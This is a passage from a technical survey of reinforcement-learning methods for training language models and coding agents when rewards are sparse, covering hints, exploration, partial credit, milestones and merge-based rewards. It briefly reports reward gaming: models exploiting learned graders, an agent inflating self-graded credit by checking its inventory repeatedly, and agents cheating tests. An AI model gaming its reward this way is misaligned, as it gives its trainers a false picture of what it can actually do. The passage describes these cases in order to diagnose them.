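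The hint has to stay in the prompt when the software calculates the update. If the update treats a hinted solution as a response to the problem alone, the calculation no longer matches how the model produced the text. In the test, that version scored 56.5, compared with 59.2 when the hint stayed in. Keeping the hint makes the solution more likely *given the hint*. Whether the model also improves without the hint depends on the same weights being useful in both cases, which no formula guarantees.

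Writing hints and repeating failed groups made training take 2.3 times as long as with GRPO. A lighter version, which chooses the level of detail from the previous pass through the data, took 1.2 times as long and scored slightly lower. Both versions need a reference solution for every problem, so hints can't help with a problem that nobody has solved.

### Varying the plan instead of the tokens

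Exploring different *strategies* doesn't require a known solution. When a model fails repeatedly, its attempts often differ in wording or small details but follow the same mistaken plan. Sampling tokens more randomly may only add errors to that plan.

Suppose a model chooses the right plan once in 10,000 attempts and then carries it out successfully 20% of the time, so its pass rate is 0.002%. If the trainer can get it to choose the right plan 2% of the time, the pass rate rises to 0.4%, which is 200 times as high, even though the model is no better at carrying out the plan.

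In *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026), Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues tried to achieve this at Apple. Before each action, the agent writes a short description of what it intends to do. The software draws the tokens of this description more randomly than usual, then draws the action less randomly. After some failed attempts, the software adds the failed strategies to the next prompt, with an instruction to criticize them and propose something different. It adds strategies that worked to other prompts.

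In one example, an agent had to create a text file in a phone app. This required opening a menu to change the file extension, but the agent kept tapping slightly different points on the file name. When it first wrote out varied strategies, its taps covered several parts of the screen, including the menu.

The researchers tested strategy-guided exploration on 606 difficult programming problems, using a model with 4 billion weights. Given 2,048 attempts at each problem, the base model solved 69% of them at least once. Strategy-guided exploration raised the single-attempt success rate to 73%, compared with 64% for the best of the other training methods. To average 73%, a model must sometimes solve at least 73% of the problems, so the trained model must have learned at least 4% of them, or about 24, that the base model had failed in all 2,048 attempts. On programming problems outside its training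 set, the trained model's success rate was 29.2%, compared with 22.0% for GRPO and 13.5% for the base model.

This is direct evidence that a model can learn tasks it had never been seen to solve, without easier versions or known solutions. But 2,048 failures are compatible with a pass rate of about 0.15%, so the right programs may have been rare rather than absent. The agent also received more feedback than a pass or fail. It could revise its programs after seeing their output, and the prompts about failed strategies could include failed tests and error messages.

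Szot and colleagues tested the limits of the method on 144 problems that the 4-billion-weight model had failed in all of 256 attempts. For most of these tests they trained a model twice as large, which may have been able to solve some of the problems from the start. Varying only the strategy worked better than using the same randomness for every token, and reflecting on failures helped more than reflecting on successes. The method improved training for the models with 4 and 8 billion weights. A model with 600 million weights stayed close to zero with or without it, probably because it could not produce plans that were different enough or carry them out.

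## Can demonstrations or partial credit supply the missing signal?

Demonstrations can supply the signal if someone can already solve the task, and partial credit can if someone can measure progress toward a solution. A model can copy solved examples until it succeeds often enough to learn from reward, but copying can damage skills it already has. In one experiment, partial credit helped a model master a family of puzzles after it had failed all 128 attempts at each one. However, a model can also collect partial credit without getting any closer to the goal.

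### Starting from example solutions

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much supervised fine-tuning before reward training helps on a deliberately simple task. A model got a reward only if its output contained a particular movie quote, word for word. Some models went straight to reward training, while others were first fine-tuned on a mixture in which a fifth of the examples contained the quote. The table shows how often each model produced the quote.

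| Model | No examples, before reward training | No examples, after | With examples, before reward training | With examples, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 42.8% | 100% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | 28.8% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 14.0% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 8.0% | 92.5% |

Without examples, Qwen3-8B never produced the quote, so reward training changed nothing. Qwen2-7B made little progress for about 40 updates and then learned it almost perfectly. With examples, all four models learned it.

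These examples contained the entire answer, so the experiment can't show whether copying helps with new problems. An agent experiment offers better evidence. In *Utilizing and Calibrating Hindsight Process Rewards via Reinforcement with Mutual Information Self-Evaluation*, Yao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 8 billion weights to find its way around a simulated house and cook a meal. Their reward training raised its success rate in unseen test houses from 17.2% to 28.9%. A version that first copied expert demonstrations reached 58.5% before any reward training and 62.7% afterward, so most of the improvement came from the demonstrations.

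Training a pretrained model directly with reinforcement learning can fail because the model makes basic mistakes. *Cell-o1* (2025) reports that a pretrained model given biology puzzles kept making formatting errors and assigning wrong labels. Its rewards were zero or negative, and it made no meaningful progress until it had learned to imitate worked examples. *Reason-to-Recommend* (2025) reports a milder case in product recommendation, where the model without fine-tuning learned more slowly than the fine-tuned one and never caught up.

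Still, *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025), a survey of agents that search for information, found that about half of the papers it covered skipped training on examples. Papers that included this stage reported faster and more stable training. The benefit presumably depends on how often the model succeeds at the start, since Bansal and colleagues found that examples added nothing on grade-school problems once a model had seen enough text.

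### What copying costs

Demonstrations require someone to solve the task first. *Deep Research* (2025), another survey, describes collecting expert attempts by hand as laborious, expensive and hard to scale, so developers often copy a stronger model instead. For *DR Tulu* (2025), a research agent, the developers had GPT-5 answer the questions and kept only attempts in the expected format. Copying works only if a stronger model can do the task.

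A model can also learn from its own best outputs. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) describes a base model that mixed languages and wrote irrelevant text early in reward training. The model's developers fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own filtered answers before starting reward training. Such examples can make good behavior more common, but they can't include a solution that the model never produces.

A model trained on demonstrations also picks up their style. Fu and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 4 billion weights on reference solutions to difficult mathematics problems. Its chance of solving a training problem within eight attempts rose from 29% to 61%, but its single-attempt score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, fell from 51% to 10%. The reference solutions were finished write-ups without the long reasoning that the model normally does first, so it had probably learned to skip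 that reasoning.

Reward training doesn't necessarily repair such damage. *Beyond Corrected Actions*, an October 2026 paper on training agents with written critiques, compared three starting points for 300 updates of GRPO. A model that had first copied a stronger model's attempts earned more reward on the training tasks than one that started without examples, but it did no better on held-out tasks. The researchers suspect that it had copied patterns specific to the training tasks, which reward training then reinforced. A model that had first trained on critiques did about 5% better than both on the held-out tasks.

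The fine-tuning method matters too. *PriFT* (2026) compared several ways to prepare models for reward training on reasoning tasks. A variant called DFT produced better models than ordinary fine-tuning before reward training, but they improved less during it. The paper's own method, which changes the pretrained model less than DFT does, gave the best final results. A model with a higher initial pass rate is therefore not always a better starting point.

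### Why the safest kind of partial credit is not enough

Partial credit doesn't require the model to copy anyone, but it can change what the model is trying to achieve. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to avoid this. Their method, *potential-based shaping*, assigns every situation a number Φ, its potential, which estimates progress. If later rewards count as much as earlier ones, each step earns:

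bonus = Φ(after the step) − Φ(before the step)

Suppose reproducing a bug raises the potential from 0 to 0.3, and finding the faulty file raises it to 0.6. The agent earns 0.3 for each step. If it loses track of the file and finds it again, it loses 0.3 and then regains it, so repeating the step earns nothing extra. When the attempt ends, the potential returns to zero and the agent loses the 0.6 it had earned.

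Over a whole attempt, the bonuses cancel out except for the starting potential:

total = outcome reward − Φ(start)

All attempts at a task start from the same situation, so shaping changes every attempt's total reward by the same amount. The policy with the highest average reward therefore stays the same.

For the same reason, this method can't give GRPO the missing signal. If all eight attempts in a group fail, their total rewards are equal however much progress each one made, so all the advantages are zero. Crediting each step only with the rewards that follow it doesn't help either. Those rewards add up to the outcome minus the potential before the step. The step can't affect that potential, so subtracting it acts as a baseline and leaves the average gradient unchanged.

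Shaping can speed up methods that learn to predict future reward one step at a time, such as DQN, because it puts information close to the action that matters. Shang and colleagues note that the theory of shaping has mostly left out how policy gradients behave. A policy-gradient method can learn about progress from failures alone only if failed attempts keep some of their credit.

### From tests passed to full solutions

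In programming, the share of tests passed is a natural form of partial credit. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, tried it on puzzles in their DELTA benchmark that are based on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game. The model writes a program for a factory that accepts or rejects robots according to the colored tape they carry. In one family of puzzles, the program must accept a robot only if its tape contains a certain sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. The researchers invented a programming language for the puzzles so the model could not have seen solutions.

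Their model had 4 billion weights and solved none of the puzzles in 128 attempts each. Over the 100 test puzzles that would be 12,800 failures, so its average pass rate was probably below about 0.02%. They trained it in three ways:

- With a reward only for passing every test, it learned nothing.
- With the share of tests passed as the reward, it improved for about 100 updates and then stopped. Fewer than one in 10,000 attempts passed every test.
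- With a warm-up on the share of tests, followed by a reward only for passing all of them, it eventually solved nearly every puzzle.

After the switch in the third version, the full-pass rate stayed below 1% for about 450 updates and then rose abruptly. Each update used 768 attempts, so even a rate of 0.01% would produce about one success every 13 updates. The warm-up only had to make success common enough for the model to learn from the pass-or-fail reward.

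Training with partial credit alone may have stalled because some useless programs score well. For example, a program that accepts every robot passes every test in which the robot should be accepted.

Sun and colleagues also tried to shorten the wait before the sudden rise. Reusing earlier successful attempts made the rise come sooner but slowed the learning that followed. Showing the model which tests it had failed also made the rise come sooner, but it made training less stable.

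The warm-up did not work on a harder family of puzzles, where the share of tests passed rose slightly and then leveled off, and the model never wrote a fully correct program. Easier puzzles could replace the warm-up if they required a similar method. Practice at recognizing other tape patterns led to nearly complete mastery, while equally difficult puzzles about comparing numbers did not help. Similarly, only some of the smaller star graphs helped with the large ones.

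### When half-right answers get in the way

Partial credit can hold a model back once it sometimes succeeds completely. Shang and colleagues trained a small model to follow two instructions at once, one of which might be to start the response with a verb. One version received a reward of 0.5 for each instruction it followed, while the other received 1 for following both and 0 otherwise.

If the model initially followed one instruction much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while it learned both with the stricter reward. If it followed both about equally often, either reward tended to work. With some unequal pairs, however, the model learned both instructions quickly with partial credit, even where the stricter reward failed.

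The nearly correct answer worth 0.9 caused the same problem, crowding out the best answer because the model gave it more often. Shang and colleagues prove that the resulting delay can be arbitrarily long if the excellent answer is rare enough at the start. Scoring the mediocre answer as a complete failure can therefore speed up learning. This supports Sun and colleagues' approach of giving partial credit while full success is practically absent and switching to a pass-or-fail reward afterward.

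### Grading the steps

Mathematics problems have no passing tests to count, so trainers often use a second model to grade the reasoning. Clay and colleagues tried this on one competition problem, where the task is to find how many pairs of whole numbers between −100 and 100 satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The left side factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y), so a solver can count the pairs on two lines and subtract the one they share, which gives 117. The grader gave credit for five components of the known solution, with larger rewards for later ones.

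Before training, a model with 7 billion weights was right 3.9% of the time. Rewarding only the final answer raised this to 10.2%, while grading each step raised it to 92.2%. In another copy that had been deliberately trained away from the correct answer, grading each step raised the average reward to about 0.6, but the model never gave the right answer in the final test of 128 attempts.

This was close to an ideal case, with one problem, a known solution and a grader designed for it. DeepSeek tried step-grading models while developing R1 and gave them up. It found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether one was correct. It also reported that models learn to exploit a learned grader, and that retraining the grader takes extra computing power and complicates the process.

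A model can write many correct reasoning steps that do nothing to solve the problem. Fu and colleagues trained a model on artificial word problems and used another model to check whether each part of its reasoning was logically consistent. On problems with eight operations, the model trained this way solved 33%, compared with 68% for one trained with a reward based on the final answer.

### Rewards for reaching milestones

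Fu and colleagues' own method, *progressive point matching*, rewards progress toward the answer instead. It needs one reference solution per problem, but the model doesn't copy that solution. A language model turns the solution into a list of milestones. If the problem is to find x, the number of high schools in a town, the milestones might be that the town has 8 middle schools, that the total is x + 8, that the total is 11, and that x is therefore 3. The software cuts each attempt into segments, and a judge model counts the milestones reached by the end of each one. A segment's reward is the increase in that count.

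Simply counting milestones could score a failed attempt above a successful one. With these four milestones, an attempt that reaches the first three and then fails would score 3, while one that finds the answer by a completely different route would score only 1. Fu and colleagues therefore add a rule they call *shortcutting*, which also counts a milestone as reached once the model has reached every milestone that depends on it. Every milestone leads to the final answer, so reaching the answer completes the list and scores 4.

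The rewards in an attempt add up to its final count, and only the correct answer guarantees the maximum. If some policy can always reach the answer, the best policies are therefore the same as under a pass-or-fail reward. Failed attempts keep their partial credit, unlike in potential-based shaping. The guarantee doesn't cover tasks that no policy can solve reliably, where reaching three milestones every time would earn more than solving the problem half the time and otherwise reaching none.

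Their main theorem shows how much signal the milestones add. Suppose a task has n milestones, and the model reaches each with probability p once it has reached the ones it depends on. It must reach all of them to succeed, so the pass rate is pⁿ. Song and colleagues' bound limits the signal-to-noise ratio of one attempt to the square root of the pass rate, which here is p^(n/2). Fu and colleagues prove that the ratio does shrink at this rate as n grows under an outcome reward.

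If each attempt instead receives one score for the share of milestones it reaches, the ratio shrinks only as 1/√n, provided the dependence between milestones is limited. The number of attempts needed for a clear signal grows as the inverse square of the ratio. The table shows this growth for p = 0.7, omitting constant factors.

| Milestones | Attempts with an outcome reward | Attempts with one score for milestones reached |
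|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35 | 10 |
| 20 | 1,250 | 20 |
| 40 | 1.6 million | 40 |

Rewarding each segment separately usually works better still, because luck in one part of an attempt no longer affects the credit for the others. The ratio then grows as √n if the milestones are independent, and stays roughly constant if each depends on the one before. When they are dependent, however, most of the signal concerns the early milestones. At p = 0.7, the model reaches the twentieth in only 0.08% of attempts, so it has to become reliable at the early ones first.

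The experiments on artificial word problems broadly agree with the theory. The table gives the success rates of a 1.7-billion-parameter model after equal amounts of training.

| Reward | 8 operations | 16 operations | 24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Final answer only | 68.4% | 8.4% | 9.1% |
| Milestones, one score per attempt | 75.8% | 33.4% | 8.9% |
| Milestones, scored by segment | 65.2% | 41.5% | 19.1% |

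Scoring by segment did not help on the shortest problems but roughly doubled the success rate on the longest. The milestone runs also rewarded the final answer. Without that reward, the success rate on the longest problems fell from 19.1% to 6.3%, close to its starting level. Fu and colleagues say the reward helped the model learn to format its answers and finish within the token limit. Dividing advantages by the standard deviation, as GRPO normally does, was almost as damaging as removing the final-answer reward.

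A harder test used 382 mathematics problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts but could sometimes solve when given the first ten paragraphs of a reference solution. About 0.2% of attempts could contribute to training with an outcome reward, compared with about 95% with milestones.

| Training method | Success in one attempt | Success within eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 2.3% |
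| GRPO, final answer only | 0.4% | 2.3% |
| Starting from part of the reference solution | 1.2% | 6.3% |
| Milestones without shortcutting | 2.1% | 9.3% |
| Milestones with shortcutting | 3.5% | 14.8% |

These figures come from training with about 4,000 tokens per attempt and testing with about 16,000. When Fu and colleagues doubled the token limit for training, the version without shortcutting did slightly better in one attempt (4.1% versus 3.9%), so the practical value of that rule is uncertain. Rewarding milestones only in their original order removed nearly all the benefit, which suggests that the model needed to be free to reach them in a different order.

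With this method, a model can therefore start learning where it couldn't with an outcome reward, but most of these problems remained unsolved. The method also requires a solution to every training problem, and Fu and colleagues have not tested it on long coding tasks.

### Credit in hindsight

Other methods try to work out, after an attempt has ended, which steps mattered. In *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) show the model the successful outcome and calculate the probability it then assigns to each of its earlier actions. They raise an action's credit if its probability is above the attempt's average and lower it if below, by at most 20% either way. They then compare the adjusted credit across the group and add the result to the usual GRPO advantage.

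A model with 7 billion weights trained this way had a success rate of 91.4% on ALFWorld's simulated household tasks, compared with 77.6% for GRPO. In WebShop's simulated store, it succeeded 73.8% of the time, compared with 66.1% for GRPO, and took about 5.8 steps per task instead of 7.8. The extra calculation took only 8.3% of training time because the model scores existing text without writing anything new. The GRPO success rates come from an earlier paper, although Tan and colleagues used the same settings.

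When no attempt succeeds, this method can't help. Each step's credit is:

credit = hindsight adjustment × final reward (discounted for delay)

If every final reward is zero, every step's credit is also zero, no matter how the credit is adjusted. The experiments also included a small penalty for invalid actions, which might teach a model to issue valid commands but not to finish the task. Hindsight credit, like VinePPO on the small star graphs, makes better use of successes that already occur.

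An older technique, *hindsight relabeling*, lets an agent learn from failures. As Fu and colleagues describe it, the trainer rewrites the goal so that a failed attempt counts as a success at something else. If an agent tried to fix one bug but fixed another, the attempt would become an example of fixing the second. But the attempt must have achieved something worth describing, which rules out the random text of an untrained model.

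### Credit without progress

Another way to learn from failures is to have the model grade its own steps. In the cooking experiment, Yao and colleagues showed the model each finished attempt, including the failed ones, and asked it to mark every action as useful or not. They used these marks as additional rewards.

The model overrated the "inventory" command, which lists what the agent is carrying, marking it as useful 81% of the time. Inventory checks rose from 8.5% of its actions before training to 24.3% after training with its own marks, because the agent had learned to check its belongings repeatedly instead of cooking.

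To fix this, Yao and colleagues added a reward for realistic grading. It was highest when the share of actions the model marked as useful was within 10 percentage points of the share of the game's points that the attempt had earned. Inventory checks fell to 14.3% of actions, and the success rate on test houses rose from 25.6% to 28.9%. Even the flawed marks had done slightly better than PPO without marks, which had a success rate of 24.5%. Random marks lowered the rate to 19.0%, and deliberately reversed marks left the agent writing nonsense.

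Another defense is to reward increases in progress, so that an agent earns no credit for looking at the same inventory a second time. The trainer can also switch to a pass-or-fail reward once full successes appear, which leaves the model less time to exploit the partial reward. Both defenses still need a sound measure of progress, and even a set of tests can be a poor measure if an agent finds a way to cheat.

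If every attempt earns zero points, calibrating the grades against real results removes most of the partial credit, because the model gets the most calibration reward for marking almost all its actions as useless. In the same study, another model, Gemma2-9B, could not follow WebShop's required format, and its success rate stayed at 0% with ordinary PPO, self-graded steps and calibrated grades. A few demonstrations of the format would probably have helped it more.

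## How are coding agents trained, and could merged code be the reward?

Developers mostly train coding agents by rewarding them for passing automated tests, starting from models that already solve some of the tasks. Merged code could also be a reward for today's agents, because maintainers accept most of what those agents submit. But the reward would be slow and noisy, and it wouldn't help an untrained model, which would never submit anything worth merging.

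### Three recipes from 2025

*SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025), an early project, based its reward on code that maintainers had already merged, so it needed no new verdicts from them. It collected *pull requests*, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers can merge or reject, and selected merged ones that fixed a reported bug. A model with 70 billion weights received the bug report and the full text of the relevant files, then wrote a patch in a single answer. Its reward was the textual similarity between its patch and the merged one, from 0 to 1, or −1 if the answer was in the wrong format.

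This reward is almost never sparse, because nearly every readable patch resembles the merged one to some degree. It also requires no test runs. However, a correct fix written differently can score badly, and a wrong one that differs from the merged patch by a single character can score almost 1. The trained model solved 41.0% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, but the system wrote 500 patches for each issue and used tests to pick the one it submitted, so this isn't a single-attempt pass rate.

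In *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) trained an agent that had to explore a project's code on its own. Their starting model had 72 billion weights and solved 11.4% of SWE-bench Verified. Its main problem was badly formatted commands. They ran it ten times on each of 7,249 training tasks, kept the 6,548 attempts that passed the tests (about 9%), and fine-tuned the model on those, skipping any step that had caused a formatting error.

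The researchers then trained the agent with rewards, giving it ten attempts at each task. An attempt earned 1 if its patch passed the tests and 0 otherwise, minus a penalty for taking too many steps. In a second stage, they let the agent work for longer and removed tasks that it had never solved or already solved about two thirds of the time.

| Stage | Solved in one attempt | Solved within ten attempts |
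|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 11.4% | 31.0% |
| After fine-tuning on its own successes | 20.5% | 43.0% |
| After the first stage of reward training | 35.7% | 54.6% |
| After the second stage | 39.0% | 58.4% |

Reward training raised pass@10 as well as pass@1, so the agent could solve more issues within ten attempts, not just solve the same ones more reliably. This doesn't contradict Yue and colleagues, whose base models often overtook the trained ones only after tens or hundreds of attempts.

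Luo, Jain and colleagues left out the fine-tuning when they trained the agent DeepSWE. They trained Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion weights, on 4,500 tasks for six days on 64 graphics processors. The agent received a reward only if it submitted its work and passed every test. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 23% to 42.2% in 200 updates. The model could already solve almost one issue in four before this training, which the announcement describes as "from scratch". At that 23% pass rate, 88% of groups of eight attempts contain both successes and failures.

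### Recipes from 2026

Newer recipes start from much stronger models. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that Cursor, a code editor company, built from Kimi K2.5, an open model with about a trillion weights. The company continued pretraining on mostly code, fine-tuned the model briefly, and then used reward training on tasks that imitate real sessions in Cursor's editor. During reward training, both the model's average score and its best score among several attempts rose. The final model solved 73.7% of SWE-bench Multilingual and 61.7% of Terminal-Bench, which tests work on the command line.

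Cursor also tested whether the additional pretraining was worthwhile by giving a smaller model three different amounts of it, followed by the same kind of fine-tuning and identical reward training. Versions that predicted code better before reward training earned more reward after a fixed number of updates. Coding agents therefore seem to benefit from relevant text in the same way as the small mathematics models that Bansal and colleagues studied.

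The company doesn't divide advantages by the standard deviation, because its reward includes more than correctness. Suppose all eight attempts at a task fail, and four of them lose 0.01 for being too long. With GRPO's division, the shorter failures get an advantage of +1 and the longer ones −1, as if four attempts had succeeded and four had failed. Without it, the advantages are only +0.005 and −0.005. The division can therefore turn a small side reward into a strong signal on a task the model never solves, and in this example that signal only trains the model to make its failed attempts shorter.

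Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes one of the largest published runs. The model has 501 billion weights and uses about 23 billion of them for each token. After brief fine-tuning on successful attempts by an earlier version, it made more than 100 million attempts in four weeks, about 19 times as many as DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The tasks included mathematics, science and other work with tools as well as coding. On DeepSWE, a 2026 benchmark with the same name as the earlier agent, the model solved 35% of the tasks when the run was 79% complete and 41% at the end. Reflection AI introduced harder software tasks between those two measurements.

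Coding agents vary widely in how long they take per attempt. Half of Beam's attempts took less than about 12 minutes, but 2% took over an hour, and about one update in five included an attempt of more than six hours. The training software therefore keeps updating the model while slow attempts continue, and discards attempts that miss a deadline.

Reward training doesn't always add much to a strong model. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), the coding stage raised the score on SWE-bench Verified from 65.6% to 67.8%, but later training lowered it back to 65.6%. The same stage raised the score on Terminal-Bench from 38.8% to 40.2%, and the released model reached 42.7%.

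Scores on SWE-bench Verified from different years and companies are hard to compare because the agents use different tools, and because the issues come from public projects that a model may have seen during pretraining. According to Cursor, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark after finding that leading models could reproduce some of the official patches from memory. In their experiment with software tasks, Pu and colleagues guarded against part of this problem by excluding training tasks that came from any project in the benchmark.

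### What the recipes share

These agents all start reward training with some successes. Most get their reward from tests, and most of their trainers remove tasks on which every attempt fails. This filter can remove many tasks. *TreeFlex* (2026) had 500 training tasks for two kinds of agent. Only 217 gave mixed results for one agent and 191 for the other, and half gave mixed results for neither.

A task that an agent never solves may also be broken. Its description may leave out something that the tests check, or the software it needs may not run. Reflection AI used other models to examine groups of attempts that had all failed and check whether the task was difficult or broken. It also discarded command-line tasks that a strong model failed repeatedly, though it acknowledged that such failures don't prove a task is impossible.

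A capable agent often fails by a small margin. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) examined a model that failed 83 of the 113 tasks in the DeepSWE benchmark before reward training. Its median failed attempt passed 86% of the tests for the requested change, and 84% of the failed attempts broke nothing that had worked before. After training, the median attempt took 98 steps instead of 150. Such a model needs to become more thorough, which is much easier to reinforce than an ability to program.

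In *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) describes training a 14-billion-parameter model on about 280 SWE-bench tasks with a pass-or-fail reward. At first the training collapsed. Verma stabilized it, but the model still learned nothing because it rarely fixed a bug by chance. Verma then planned to have the model learn from a stronger one instead.

Model size can't be the whole explanation. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, another model with 14 billion weights reached 32.1% on SWE-bench Verified after training on a filtered set of tasks with rewards from tests alone. Adding a reward based on the model's own judgment of its behavior raised this to 34.7%, whereas a random reward gave 30.9%. The choice of starting model and tasks probably decided whether training worked.

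### Long tasks with many tool calls

Research on travel planning shows the stage before the first success more clearly. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) used a benchmark in which an agent searches for flights, hotels and restaurants and must meet every constraint, such as the budget. They fine-tuned three models on 1,198 successful attempts by a stronger model and compared four rewards. One was pass or fail, two gave partial credit, and one moved from partial credit to pass or fail during training.

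| Model size | Success before training | After fine-tuning | After pass-or-fail reward | After the best of the four rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | 0.0% | 6.9% | 33.8% | 34.9% |
| 3 billion weights | 0.0% | 12.2% | 46.6% | 49.9% |
| 7 billion weights | 0.1% | 19.7% | 60.9% | 62.8% |

In experiments by Wu and colleagues, the pass-or-fail reward more than tripled the success rate of every fine-tuned model and scored only one to three points below the best reward. Because it was never the best, they conclude that feedback on the outcome alone is insufficient for long tasks. The results fit better with the view of Pu and colleagues that an outcome reward can be enough once a model succeeds sometimes. The most detailed version of partial credit also lowered the largest model's average score on unrelated questions from 41.9% to 36.7%, while the pass-or-fail reward lowered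 it to 38.7%.

The difficulty of the training tasks mattered more than the reward. Using a reward that shifted from partial credit to pass or fail, the 3-billion-parameter model reached 49.9% when trained on a mix of easy, medium and hard tasks, 45.3% when trained only on easy tasks, and 25.9% when trained only on hard ones.

An agent can also lose its training signal after a good start. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small models on simple games and on shopping in WebShop, a simulated store. In several games, performance rose at first and then collapsed. The models reasoned in many ways early in training but later repeated the same phrases and choices, a pattern Wang and colleagues call the "Echo Trap". Nearly identical attempts tend to earn the same reward, so the signal can disappear even on tasks well within the model's ability.

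The spread of the rewards often fell before training collapsed. In a game about crossing a frozen lake, it fell sharply around update 40, while the average reward didn't collapse until about update 90. The spread also falls when a model masters its tasks, so a drop isn't always a bad sign. To delay the collapse, the researchers trained only on the tasks with the most varied results. With PPO on the frozen lake, keeping three quarters of the tasks extended stable training from 100 to 140 updates, and keeping half prevented the collapse. The method helped less with GRPO. Training in the store did not collapse, which the researchers attribute to the model's knowledge of language and its high initial rewards.

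### How often do maintainers merge agents' code?

Current agents often get their code merged. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) counted 33,596 pull requests from five coding agents on GitHub, a site that hosts software projects. Maintainers had merged 71.5% and closed 21.6% without merging, and the rest were still open. If each attempt had a 71.5% chance of success, 93% of groups of eight attempts would contain both successes and failures.

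Merge rates vary widely around the average. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) reports rates of 83% for OpenAI Codex, 65% for Cursor, 59% for Claude Code, 54% for Devin and 43% for GitHub Copilot. Codex opened almost two thirds of the pull requests, and the other four agents together had a merge rate of only 51%. Rates also varied by task. Maintainers merged 84% of documentation changes, 64% of fixes and 55% of performance improvements. The ranking of the agents differs between studies, and *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that Claude had the highest acceptance rate.

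These percentages don't measure how often an agent can complete an arbitrary task, because people chose the tasks and some failed attempts presumably never became pull requests. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites research in which maintainers of popular projects accepted agents' pull requests less often than those of human developers.

Maintainers may still reject code that passes the tests. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in March that maintainers would reject roughly half of the agents' patches that pass the tests of SWE-bench Verified. The estimate accounts for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. According to The Decoder, four maintainers of three well-known Python projects reviewed 296 contributions for the study. METR doesn't interpret the result as a fundamental limit on the agents, because the agents couldn't revise their patches after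 criticism, as a human developer could. The agents were also from 2024 and 2025.

Tests can be too strict as well as too lenient. OpenAI points out that developers write the tests in a pull request to check one particular change, so those tests can reject a different but equally valid solution.

### Merging as the reward

A merge decision, like a test result, supplies at most one bit of information. At a merge rate of 71.5%, it supplies 0.86 bits on average, however many hours the agent worked. The two rewards differ in the resources needed to obtain that bit and in how reliable it is.

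Maintainers can take hours or days to decide whether to merge a change. The median decision took less than an hour for Codex, but *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* gives medians of 13 hours for Copilot and 9 hours for Devin, and some very slow decisions raise the averages above 80 hours for both. Policy gradients work best on attempts by the current model, and a model that changes several times a day would be many versions ahead by the time such a slow decision arrived. A trainer could use only the quick decisions, but those may come from easier changes or friendlier maintainers.

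Maintainers also can't judge enough attempts for training. Beam made about 3,000 times as many attempts in training as there were pull requests in the GitHub collection, although many of Beam's tasks did not involve software projects.

Merging is a difficult reward to use with GRPO, because GRPO compares several attempts at the same task. A maintainer who receives eight good fixes for one bug will normally merge one and reject the other seven. Those seven would get a negative advantage because they arrived too late, even if they were just as good. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* describes research in which duplication is already among the common reasons for rejection. A trainer could avoid the problem by submitting one attempt per bug and using a second network to predict the chance of a merge, as in PPO.

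Whether a pull request is merged depends on more than its code. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) describes an older study of 659,501 pull requests, in which an author's history with a project and personal connections to its maintainers raised acceptance more than the presence of tests did. In another study, 33% of agents' rejected pull requests had no visible reason for the rejection. Alam, Mondal and Roy spent about 100 hours reading 326 unmerged fixes for *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) and found 12 reasons for failure.

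Random errors in the verdicts slow learning without changing its direction. Suppose maintainers merge 80% of good patches and 30% of bad ones. If a share q of the agent's patches is good, its merge rate is:

0.3 × (1 − q) + 0.8 × q = 0.3 + 0.5q

The gradient of the merge rate is then half the gradient of q. When about half the patches are good, the noise in each verdict is nearly the same as with a perfect judge, so the trainer needs about four times as many attempts to get an equally clear signal.

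Systematic preferences are more troublesome because the agent can learn them. If an agent can choose its own tasks, a reward for merging favors documentation over performance improvements. It also favors small changes, because maintainers merged larger ones less often in several studies cited by *Reviewing Beyond the Change*. And it favors code that looks right to a reviewer. *Merged, Not Measured* cites a study of 1,210 merged bug fixes in which merging was a poor indicator of the code's quality afterwards.

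Trainers can still use past merges on a large scale, as Wei and colleagues did with their similarity score. More often, they turn each merged change into a task with tests. For its software tasks, Reflection AI takes the project as it was before the change and requires that the tests fail there and pass once the change is applied. Trainers can then use a maintainer's past decision to reward any number of new attempts within minutes.

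### Training on what users accept

Users of a code editor react much faster than maintainers, and Cursor has trained two products on their reactions. The first, Tab, suggests the next edit while a person types. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the principle with a simplified reward: +0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it, and 0 if the model shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion earns on average:

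0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by suggesting something only when p is above 25%. The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion.

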